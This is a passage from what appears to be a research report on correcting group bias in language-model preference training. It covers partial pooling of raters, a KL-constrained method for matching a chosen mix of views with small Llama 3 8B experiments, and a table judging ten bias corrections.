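*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the closest counterpart to MRP, though it ranks language models rather than training them. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversation. Each model gets an overall score plus partially pooled adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and the method uses census counts to correct for the mix of raters. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places within an ethnic group.

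This structure could also serve as a reward model, though nobody seems to have trained a language model that way. Because the adjustments add up, it would miss a preference found only in a small group such as older Black conservatives. The study collected at least 1,848 comparisons for each of its 22 groups, so it did not test how well the method handles very scarce data.

Even measuring success is difficult for small groups. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested how well models predict which comments the members of various Reddit communities preferred. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers. The benchmark partially pools votes by moving the approval rate of a comment with few votes toward that of the whole post. But small communities probably cast fewer votes, which makes the answer key less reliable, so accuracy could fall even if models understood every community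 equally well.

### Matching a chosen mix of views

The method that Dierking and colleagues propose for building a declared mix of perspectives into reward training starts from the usual objective and adds a limit:

KL(mix of perspectives in the answers, chosen mix) ≤ ε

The tolerance ε sets how far the answers may depart from the chosen mix. With two perspectives and an even split as the target, a tolerance of 0.08 allows a split of up to about 70–30. If ordinary reward training would produce a 97–3 split, the limit changes it to about 70–30, but it leaves a 60–40 split unchanged.

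Dierking and colleagues prove that the best model under this limit differs from one produced by ordinary reward training only in how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the answers keep the same relative probabilities, so an argument twice as likely as another on the same side stays twice as likely.

In practice, the penalty of strength λ described earlier replaces the hard limit. This keeps a less rewarded perspective from vanishing when the pull toward the base model becomes very weak. Suppose all answers from one perspective earn 0.3 more reward than those from the other. Under ordinary training, the favoured perspective's share would then approach 100%. With a target of equal shares and λ = 0.3, it approaches 73%.

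Two small runs with Llama 3 8B tested the method. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural value and set a target mix for a second value. One language model judged which questions involved the second value and rated the answers from 1 to 7. In the first run, the rewarded side's share rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target mix on the second value fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

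The training matched the mix of answers across all relevant questions combined, not for each question. A model could therefore satisfy the target by always answering one question from the left and another from the right. Both target mixes also gave no weight to neutral answers. Much of the improvement in the second run came from reducing neutral answers from 24% to 14%, which would be a distortion if many people really are neutral.

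The choice of target matters more than the algorithm, and Dierking and colleagues leave it to the developer. An even split gives a fringe view as much space as a common one, while matching the public's actual split could leave a small group's views almost absent. Neither target suits a question with a known factual answer.

Setting a target that is meant to reflect public opinion is a survey problem. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains language models on how answers shift between people of different backgrounds. On five survey datasets, its estimates were closer to the true distribution than the training data were. Borrowing differences from other groups also helped in Kim's covariate experiment.

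A developer could also let the tolerance depend on the survey's sample size, which the present method ignores. For a target near an even split, a tolerance of 2/n corresponds roughly to the 95% margin of error from n respondents. With 20 respondents, the model could go as far as about 72–28 before the limit applied, and with 2,000 only to about 52–48.

### Verdicts

The table applies the four tests that distinguish pooling from an override. They check whether a correction responds sensibly to the amount of data, gives way to information about the person, persists after rewording and has a stated target. The survey standards are documented inputs, error margins and checks against direct estimates.

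| Correction | Data | Person | Wording | Target | Survey standards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise reweighting | Yes | Yes | Untested | Population share | Partly met | Defensible for data from known groups, because it balances a measured slant against noise. |
| Masking names | No | Yes | For names only | Average over names | Not met | Defensible where names are irrelevant, but other cues to the group need a separate audit. |
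| Swapping names in training | No | Yes | Untested | Average over names | Not met | Defensible for invented examples only, because it attaches real facts to the wrong people. |
| Instruction to ignore groups | No | Untested | Untested | No group effect | Not met | Weak, because models given the instruction still favoured women. |
| Equal shares of favourable predictions | No | No | Untested | No group difference | Partly met | Defensible as a declared rule for decisions, but it gives wrong forecasts when groups differ. |
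| Refusing group comparisons | No | No | Doubtful | None | Not met | Defensible only for questions that no evidence could answer, because it discards all evidence. |
| Separate reward models | No | Untested | Untested | None | Not met | Defensible for groups with plenty of data, because small groups' estimates stay noisy. |
| Shared reward features | Partly | Untested | Untested | Features common to all groups | Not met | Promising for very small groups, but the evidence comes from simulated preferences. |
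| Partial pooling of raters | Yes | Yes | Untested | Average rater | Largely met | Defensible for rating habits, but it doesn't change which answers a group is predicted to prefer. |
| Matching a mix of views | No | Untested | Untested | Developer's chosen mix | Not met | Defensible as a declared policy if the developer publishes the target and the reasons for it. |
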